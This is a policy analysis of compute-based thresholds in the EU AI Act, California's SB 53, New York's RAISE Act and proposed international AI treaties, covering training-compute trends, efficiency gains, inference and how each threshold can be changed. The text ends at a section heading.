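However, the largest models are not always the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and three times that is below the American threshold. If a regulator had raised the EU threshold fivefold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have reached 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2025. That is slightly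 above Epoch's estimate for the largest known training run, so the threshold would probably have covered no publicly known model.

Compute is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the run of 10^26 operations that Clark priced at $104 million in 2024 would cost about $31 million three years later. The law would then cover developers with fewer resources, because they could afford a run of that size, although Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips don't change what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do.

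Growth in training compute may slow. The leading companies have been expanding their computing capacity faster than the world as a whole, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, total chip production could constrain them within a few years. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew at that pace, a tenfold increase would take about two and a half years.

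### Less compute for the same capability

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well models predict text. It finds that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, and a model can predict text well without being good at much else.

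A later estimate uses a broader measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale and related capability to training compute:

C = k × log F + b

Here C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from additional compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparisons of Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability score therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

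The estimates range from 1-fold (no reduction) to 50-fold, and most of this uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold reduction per year. The Llama 3.1 models give a lower k, which attributes less of the observed progress to compute and more to better methods, so the estimated reduction is twentyfold. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

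If developers need g times less compute each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 ÷ g^t FLOP after t years. The table starts in 2023.

| Yearly reduction | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^19 |

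At a threefold reduction, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 frontier model with about $390,000 of compute at Clark's 2024 prices. At a sixfold reduction, it would need only about $48,000, and the model's training compute would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. The last row is not credible over three years, because it implies that a developer could train a model like GPT-4 with 8 × 10^19 operations, which a single A100 chip performs in three days at its full rated speed.

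These projections assume that efficiency improves at a steady rate and equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on both assumptions. For very small models, comparable to a transformer (the design behind today's language models) trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 7.9. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to the transformer from an older design accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Efficiency may therefore improve in occasional jumps, and savings at 10^25 FLOP may not carry over to runs a hundred times smaller.

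Capable models have appeared below the EU threshold. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and a commenter in the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts Kimi K2 at about 3 × 10^24. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. This is an estimate of time, so it does not show how much less compute the later models needed.

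### Raise the number or lower it?

A regulator needs to raise the threshold each year if the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, and lower it if the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. Starting from 10^25 in 2023, a threshold that followed fivefold annual growth in training compute would reach 1.25 × 10^27 after three years, while one that followed a threefold annual efficiency gain would fall to 3.7 × 10^23. The two would then differ by a factor of about 3,400.

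The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which supports raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler read the definition as referring to a changing group of models, so that the threshold has to change with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26. The drawback of raising it is that a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, stays dangerous after better models appear.

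California's law has conflicting purposes. It defines catastrophic risk by absolute numbers of deaths and amounts of property damage, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. But the legislature also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and a lower threshold would cover them. By keeping the threshold at 10^26, the legislature avoids choosing between the two aims, but the law gradually offers less protection against capable models trained with less compute.

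Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains only set a maximum speed for lowering a threshold. It could fall more slowly if society learns to defend itself, for example because AI helps security teams more than it helps hackers. Researchers may also find that models above the threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. A regulator could instead measure "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now, because researchers do not agree on which performance test to use and nobody knows a model's result before training.

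As training methods improve, inspectors enforcing a treaty against a fixed level of danger would have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, or cover small ones from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. The clusters needed would shrink faster if AI systems took over research on training methods.

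### Compute spent when a model runs

A developer can also make a model perform better without further training by using more compute each time it runs. The model might write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Computation during use is called inference. None of the three laws counts inference towards its threshold unless a developer uses it to train a model.

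Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. Yet on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 in its high setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The frontier rises by about 0.55 a year on that scale, so the difference is roughly a year of progress.

Epoch attributes the result mainly to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for the stages after it. The new techniques improved those later stages so much that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match one with $200 million of pre-training.

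OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. It also thinks OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The EU's compute count excludes experiments that contribute to a model only through what staff learn from them, so the legal count can fall while a company's total compute use rises.

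Epoch expected this to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. We have found no public estimate that would confirm the forecast. If the compute used in later training stages keeps growing, a law that counts every stage will cover more of the compute used to develop reasoning models, but still not the compute they use to answer.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or tries repeatedly, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper reviewed the AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and a British code of practice, and found that none addresses inference, the computation used to run a trained model. That finding is too strong for the AI Act as a whole, because the Commission can consider a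 model's autonomy and tools when it designates one below the threshold. The review does not cover California or New York, but their definitions also count only training and later modifications.

Adding inference compute to the existing count would not solve the problem. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a task and generates 10,000 tokens each time. At two operations per active parameter per token, this takes 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, so counting one task would hardly change the total. If the count included every customer's use, it would mostly measure the model's popularity.

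*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that including inference in a threshold is difficult because the threshold would then depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself. It suggests that legislators might keep 10^26 and add a second, lower threshold. It also notes that the danger is limited because a model's performance eventually stops improving with more inference. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual compute might be unable to use most of it.

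### Hooker's criticism and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, raised several of these problems early. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that nobody had justified the choice of 10^25 or 10^26, that researchers were poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that inference could change a model's risks without changing its training compute. Small models were also overtaking large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters.

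That comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts parameters and ignores the amount of training data. It also compares models built with different methods. It therefore shows that methods improved, which is consistent with more compute helping when the methods stay the same.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, since a first filter does not have to measure risk accurately. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses capability thresholds for the next step, stating what a model must be able to do before its developer needs additional safeguards. Transformer's undated article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made the stronger claim that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, but GPT-5 is a clear exception.

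Heim and Koessler's more careful prediction has fared slightly better. They expected that improvements after pre-training would not let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. This roughly held, since reasoning techniques saved about one order of magnitude. But they had suggested setting thresholds about one order of magnitude lower as a safety margin against such improvements, and the first big improvement used up the whole margin. They also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute because later stages used so little, but the legislators who included those stages made the better choice.

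Hooker was right about inference and about how quickly a fixed number would go out of date. But her main proposal, a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released that year, accounts only for the growth of training runs and not for gains in efficiency. The threshold would rise as training runs grew, so an efficient but dangerous model would fall further below it. Developers would find it harder to know before training whether the law would cover them. She also proposed combining several measures into a risk index, which could identify an efficient but dangerous model, but any measure of performance would come too late for precautions during training.

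The reply that a compute threshold is only a first filter has a similar gap. Closer examination can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but the filter never selects a dangerous model below it for examination. The reply therefore works best for the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and worst for California and New York, where no official can.

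## How each law's thresholds can be changed

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law, and the AI Act obliges it to do so "when necessary". France asked for an update in January 2025, but almost two years later the Commission still did not appear to have made one. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold of 10^26 operations or the revenue test of $500 million, and the same is probably true in New York.

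### The Commission's duty to update

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the article's thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the provision as a statutory duty, and the word "shall" supports that reading.

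The duty is hard to enforce because the Commission itself judges when an update is necessary. Article 51(3) sets no deadline or review interval, though the Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to amend its list of prohibited AI practices. A member state or the European Parliament could sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a legal deadline to adopt a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals. A government that sued over the compute threshold could not cite a missed deadline, so it would have to prove that an update was necessary.

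The Commission may raise or lower the threshold. The article gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware and the aim of reflecting the state of the art are reasons to raise it.

The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, so it could combine the compute threshold with test results. It probably could not exempt companies with low revenue. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only the non-essential parts of a law, and Article 51(3) mentions only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators. A court could annul a revenue exemption because it would introduce a new kind of condition.

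Some of the other European thresholds are easier to change. The 10^23 FLOP at which a model normally counts as general-purpose, and the one-third rule for companies that modify a model, appear only in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can revise the guidelines on its own, and neither Parliament nor the member states can veto the changes.

The guidelines also determine what counts towards 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission can move some models across the threshold without changing the number. Suppose a developer uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, including 0.2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data that it keeps private. If the guidelines stopped counting that compute, the total would fall to 0.9 × 10^25 and the presumption would no longer apply. But guidelines cannot override the Act, and Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

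### What Parliament and the Council can do

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states. It also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Under Article 97, which governs all the Act's delegated powers, either institution can then stop the act by objecting within three months. Either can also extend this period by three months. If both announce early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

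Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. The Council can object only by a qualified majority of governments, so France and Germany could not block a threshold by themselves. Neither institution can amend the Commission's act. If the Commission chose 5 × 10^25 and Parliament preferred 10^26, Parliament could only accept the Commission's number or reject it and keep 10^25.

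Changing a threshold would realistically take at least about five months from the published draft: one month for comments, one to revise and adopt the text, and three for possible objections. Extending the objection period would bring the total to eight months. Parliament and the Council could speed this up by waiving their right to object, but they would have little reason to hurry when governments have disagreed about the number.

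The Commission received the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, and the power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but revocation would not undo a delegated act already in force. If Parliament came to regret letting a new threshold through, it could therefore prevent further changes but would need new legislation to restore the old threshold.

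The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but kept the compute threshold and the delegated power to change it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk systems and changed many other provisions. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving Article 51 unchanged, and the European Commission's text of Article 51 as amended still gives 10^25. The Omnibus rewrote parts of Article 97, but only to add two delegated powers to the list. The power over the compute threshold is still on that list, with its original starting date.

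The Omnibus also shows that a delegated act is not always much faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it about eight months later, in July 2026. A delegated act takes as long if Parliament or the Council extends the objection period. However, the legislators had to finish before the high-risk rules began to apply in August, and a proposal to change one number would not have been as urgent.

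### The debate over a higher European number

France was the first government known to request a change. In a paper of 20 January 2025, it asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). It also called for a pause in new EU legislation. The two requests are compatible because a delegated act changes the threshold without reopening the Act.

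No new threshold had been adopted by August. Shortly before then, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their companies. The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update at the 18 September meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives advise the Commission. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital law, which became the Omnibus. This may explain why the Omnibus does not amend Article 51.

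If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the French company Mistral would benefit, because both of its models that Epoch places above 10^25 would drop out of the presumption. Support for a change came from experts as well as from governments with companies to protect. Bertuzzi names Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, among those who favoured revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets providers contest the presumption, so these experts probably wanted an easier or clearer procedure.

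In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published six reports on general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). They covered training compute thresholds, the use of safety benchmarks, and a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. In their study, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the compute threshold to 10^26.

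In February 2026 journalists saw a document listing the Commission's priorities for carrying out the AI Act. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), which summarises their reports, the Commission tentatively planned a delegated act for 2026 that "may revise" the compute threshold. It postponed further work on the qualitative criteria for designating models, along with several other measures it considered technically complex or politically sensitive. In April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

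Postponing the qualitative criteria makes a higher threshold riskier. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to rely more on designating capable models below that level, possibly including GPT-5. If the criteria for designation were no clearer than those in Annex XIII, a provider could more easily dispute how the Commission had applied them.

Raising the threshold would also free AI Office staff to examine the leading developers more closely. The office has to process a notification for every model above the threshold and answer any provider that contests the presumption. If tens of new models cross 10^25 within months, as Bertuzzi expected, the office will spend much of its time on models that are no longer advanced.

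By December 2026 the Commission had probably still not acted. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covers the AI Board's meeting of 18 November in some detail, including a presentation on technological developments, and mentions no change to the threshold. This omission is weak evidence of what officials may be drafting. Even if the Commission adopted an act in December, Parliament and the Council would have until March 2027 to object. The 10^25 threshold therefore still applied at the end of 2026, unless they waived that right or an earlier act went unnoticed.

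In 2025 the debate was mostly about burdens on European companies. In the autumn of 2026, Uuk reports, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of Parliament demanded full enforcement of the rules for frontier AI. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about matters such as compute use. The Commission would now find it harder to present a higher threshold as a technical correction, even though OpenAI and Anthropic would remain above it.

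### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions but does not let it change them. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the department must assess recent evidence and advise whether the law should define a frontier model and its two tiers of developer differently. It sends its recommendations in a report to the legislature, which can adopt, change or ignore them.

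The statute aims for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to cover developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to cover those that are also well-resourced. The department therefore has to consider who is leading the field. If training runs keep growing, it would have reason to recommend a higher compute threshold. But if some leading models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as GPT-5 may have been, it would have reason to recommend a lower threshold or a test that does not depend on compute alone.

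To cover well-resourced developers more fully, the department could recommend adding a test of assets or spending alongside the revenue test. This would include laboratories that have rich investors but little revenue.

The department must consider how predictable, simple and verifiable the test is, as well as the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations.

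If a federal law or regulation defines the same category, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It must also consider international standards, but doesn't have to align with them. The federal threshold in Biden's executive order would have been an obvious reference, but Trump revoked the order before California passed SB 53. The EU's 10^25 threshold is foreign law and probably not an "international standard", though the department may still consider it.

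Earlier California bills would have let officials change the thresholds. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, while the $100 million cost condition would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The final law dropped this power and has the department give advice instead.

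That decision made the thresholds slower to change. A California agency must normally allow at least 45 days for public comment on a regulation, and another office then has 30 working days to review it. The Attorney General might have completed a simple update in about half a year. A statutory change must pass both houses and be signed by the governor, and ordinary statutes take effect the following 1 January. If the department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the new threshold will apply from 1 January 2028.

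The legislature can act faster by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. This requires the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house. In the Senate, 29 of the 40 members voted to accept SB 53's final text, which would have met that requirement. An urgency statute would be plausible after a serious incident, but less so for a routine adjustment.

No other official can change the definitions in the meantime. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules on when a federal incident report may replace a report to the state, but not on the definitions.

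### New York's rules and Illinois' numbers

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, but it probably cannot change the Act's two thresholds, because the legislature wrote 10^26 operations and $500 million into the definitions. An agency with a general power to carry out a law can fill in details, but it cannot replace a number that the law fixes. New York's highest court enforced a similar limit in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down statewide smoking restrictions because a health agency had used a broad grant of power to make policy choices that belonged to the legislature. To let the office change the thresholds, the RAISE Act would need an explicit clause like Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act.

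The office could still influence whether developers near a threshold fall under the law, if its power covers how developers apply the definitions. For example, it could decide whether generating synthetic data counts towards the 10^26 operations, when a later modification is "material", or whether grants count as gross revenue. New York agencies must normally allow 60 days for comments on a proposed rule, so the office could settle such a question in three or four months.

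The numbers themselves can change almost as quickly when the governor and legislative leaders agree. Hochul signed the RAISE Act's amendments about three months after she and the legislature agreed on them. Without an agreement, a bill could wait for a later session, since the legislature usually finishes its work for the year in June. The legislature is not required to revisit either number.

New York also has no obligation to match changes to California's threshold. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would no longer be covered by California's law but would still be a frontier developer under New York's.

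In Illinois, as in New York, only another statute can change a number in a statute, unless the law gives an agency that power. If SB 315 contains no such delegation, only the General Assembly can change its revenue test, by passing a bill. Under the state's constitution, a bill that passes by 31 May can take effect the same year, but one that passes later cannot take effect until 1 June of the following year unless three-fifths of the members of each house vote for an earlier date.

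### Speed and notice

The times in the table are estimates, counted from the publication of a draft or bill. They assume that the people in charge want the change.

| Threshold | Who decides | Instrument | Shortest realistic time | Direction | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 FLOP | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Delegated act | About 5 months | Up or down | Yes, "when necessary" |
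| EU: 10^23 FLOP and the one-third rule | Commission | Revised guidelines | A few months, with consultation | Up or down | No |
| California: 10^26 operations and $500 million | Legislature and governor | Statute | Up to a year; weeks with two-thirds of each house | Up or down | Yearly review only |
| New York: 10^26 operations and $500 million | Legislature and governor, probably without a role for the new office | Statute | About 3 months if leaders agree | Up or down | No |
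| Illinois: revenue test | General Assembly and governor, unless the law delegates the power | Statute | One spring session | Up or down | No |

Developers need to know the threshold before they commit to a training run, but regulators need to be able to change it as the technology advances. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates, the largest run will roughly double in size during the five months that a delegated act takes, and grow fivefold during a one-year legislative cycle in California. A threshold that matches the largest run when officials propose it will be too low by the time it takes effect.

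The European delay has had little to do with procedure, since the Commission could have completed an ordinary delegated act several times in the 23 months from the French request to December 2026. The Commission's open-ended duty has also made the law less predictable for providers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They have to write safety frameworks and evaluate their models to meet duties that might disappear within a year, and they cannot tell when the Commission will decide. Providers in California at least know that the department reports every January and that any change will first appear as a public bill.

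The case for giving developers notice is much stronger when the threshold falls than when it rises. If the Commission raises the threshold, a provider above the old one loses some duties and can stop the work they required. If the Commission lowers it, a model already in training may fall into the category, leaving its provider two weeks to notify the Commission. A delegated act could therefore raise the threshold at once but delay any reduction for six months or a year. The exception is a reduction that responds to a newly discovered danger, because a long delay would defeat its purpose. In that case the Commission could designate the models concerned one by one, but neither American state could do the same.

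Letting the executive branch set the threshold allows the fastest changes but gives developers the least assurance that the rules will last. South Korea's government can change its threshold by amending a presidential decree, without a vote in parliament. In the United States, the reporting duty in Biden's order ended as soon as Trump revoked the order. Setting the threshold in statute protects developers from such reversals. It also protects the public, because an official could otherwise quietly raise the threshold until it covered no one.

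Legislators could also write a schedule into the law, for example by doubling the threshold every January. Developers would then know the 2028 threshold years in advance, and nobody would have to vote on it. But legislators would be assuming that frontier training compute will keep growing as it has. A threshold that started at 10^25 in March 2023 and rose fivefold a year would have exceeded the largest known training run by September 2025.

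## Mapping a single treaty threshold onto the existing laws

If a treaty set its threshold at 10^26 operations, the EU, California and New York could keep their existing compute thresholds. They would probably still have to change other provisions, because a treaty on AI development is likely to cover models that are never released and developers with little revenue. A threshold of 10^25 would cover many models that California and New York do not regulate, and a threshold of 10^27 would cover no publicly known model.

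### The numbers in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and lists compute thresholds for four of them. It separates thresholds for banning training from lower thresholds for requiring a licence or monitoring. The original proposals support most of these figures, but not all.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction, proposes the lowest thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty text is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI authors. Under Article IV of the draft,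 each state promises not to conduct training above the limit and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Each state must also report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international body before they begin. A separate ban applies to post-training (the stages after pre-training) above 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. MIRI therefore chose a limit far below the compute used to train today's frontier models, even though it does not consider those models dangerous yet. Training up to the limit costs about $1 million. MIRI also expected that a treaty would take one or two years to come into effect, and that better methods would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable by then. Companies could keep using models that existed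 before the treaty, including those above the limit, and could post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten list *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) as proposing a ban at 10^25. But that paper's section on thresholds mentions 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, and says that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". It also suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise the limits. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so he may know that his team intended a ban, but the section does not propose one at that number.

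Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025) has the highest numbers. It calls for hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, and its *Appendixes* give 10^27 FLOP as an example cap on training. Above a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, companies would only have to register their runs in a government database, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe this threshold as a licensing rule. Aguirre bases approval on what a model can do. A developer would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan before training a model that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, even if the model used little compute.

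Koopmanschap and Barten also report a ban at 10^27 and a licence from 10^25 for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. A brief by ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti leads, confirms the licence, but the figure for the ban rests on Koopmanschap and Barten's reading. Miotti's earlier draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), left the number for governments to agree on.

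| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lower threshold | What the lower threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Reporting, approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten only | None | Nothing |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^25 FLOP | Training licence |
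| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Registration |

Three of the four proposals therefore use two numbers, a factor of 100 apart. The existing laws correspond more closely to the lower number in each pair because they regulate training or release without prohibiting either. For Miotti and Aguirre, the lower number is the same as the EU's. A ban would be new in every jurisdiction. If set at 10^27, it would stop only models larger than any publicly known one. Lowering it to 10^24 would prevent developers from training a new model as large as any of the 33 on Epoch's list.

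Several proposals also limit processing speed, which none of the three laws does. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second, or about a thousand H100 chips, would need regular permission from a remote system to keep computing. A treaty with such a rule would require new legislation regardless of its training threshold.

### A push for a pact, but no text

There is no public sign that governments are negotiating a treaty with a compute threshold, but on 16 November 2026 the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* reported a new European effort to reach a global agreement on AI. According to Uuk's summary of the report, EU officials hoped the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress would make a deal more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress,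 though she expected this to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

Other governments had already proposed AI institutions. Germany's digital minister wanted a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. In September, Finland and Norway launched an initiative for an international AI safety body, and 20 more countries signed it, according to mitk.am's Armenian report *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին* (2026). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate an agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which cites Politico. None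 of these accounts mentions a compute threshold.

The United States is the main obstacle to a treaty. President Trump has said he opposes global regulation of AI. His ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said in September that the United States would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that the country could not beat China. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist.

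### Four thresholds against three laws

The table compares four possible treaty thresholds with the existing laws. It assumes that the treaty applies to every training run above the threshold, regardless of who conducts it or whether the model is released, and, for now, that everyone counts compute the same way. Each cell lists the models that the treaty covers but the law does not, followed by the change that would close the gap.

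| Treaty threshold | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Misses models between 10^24 and 10^25, unless the Commission designates them. Lower the presumption to 10^24 | Misses models between 10^24 and 10^26. Lower the definition to 10^24 | Same gap and change as in California |
| 10^25 | The number fits | Misses models between 10^25 and 10^26. Lower the definition to 10^25 | Same gap and change as in California |
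| 10^26 | Starts below the treaty threshold. No change to the number | The number fits | The number fits |
| 10^27 | Starts below the treaty threshold. No change to the number | Starts below the treaty threshold. No change to the number |
| Any of these | Misses unreleased models, models whose providers have rebutted the presumption, and models that are not general-purpose. Change the Act's scope and definitions | Misses models that are not general and training by the federal government, and asks little of developers with low revenue. Change the definitions and add federal law | Same gaps as in California, plus academic research at universities and models with no link to the state. Remove the exemption and add federal law |

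A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose training compute is below the thresholds in all three laws. The Commission could try to lower the EU's presumption to 10^24 by delegated act, but Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for such changes so that the threshold reflects the state of the art. A provider could argue that the frontier has moved upwards and that the Commission's real purpose is to carry out a treaty. Amending the Act would be legally safer.

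A treaty threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the same models as the European threshold. It would also cover many models that the American threshold misses, because most of the models on Epoch's list fall between the two.

A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments can detect most data centres with the capacity of about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Below that size, data centres increasingly look like ordinary commercial buildings. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about a month, so someone violating a 10^24 limit could use a site that satellites would probably miss. A run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 chips about eight years, and even 10,000 chips would need almost ten months.

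The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that deliberately hides a data centre might conceal a much larger one. The calculation still suggests that states enforcing a low threshold would have to track individual chips from the factory, because they could not rely on finding secret data centres later. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to notice than one of 10^24, but gives the difference little weight in choosing its threshold.

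### A minimum or a uniform number

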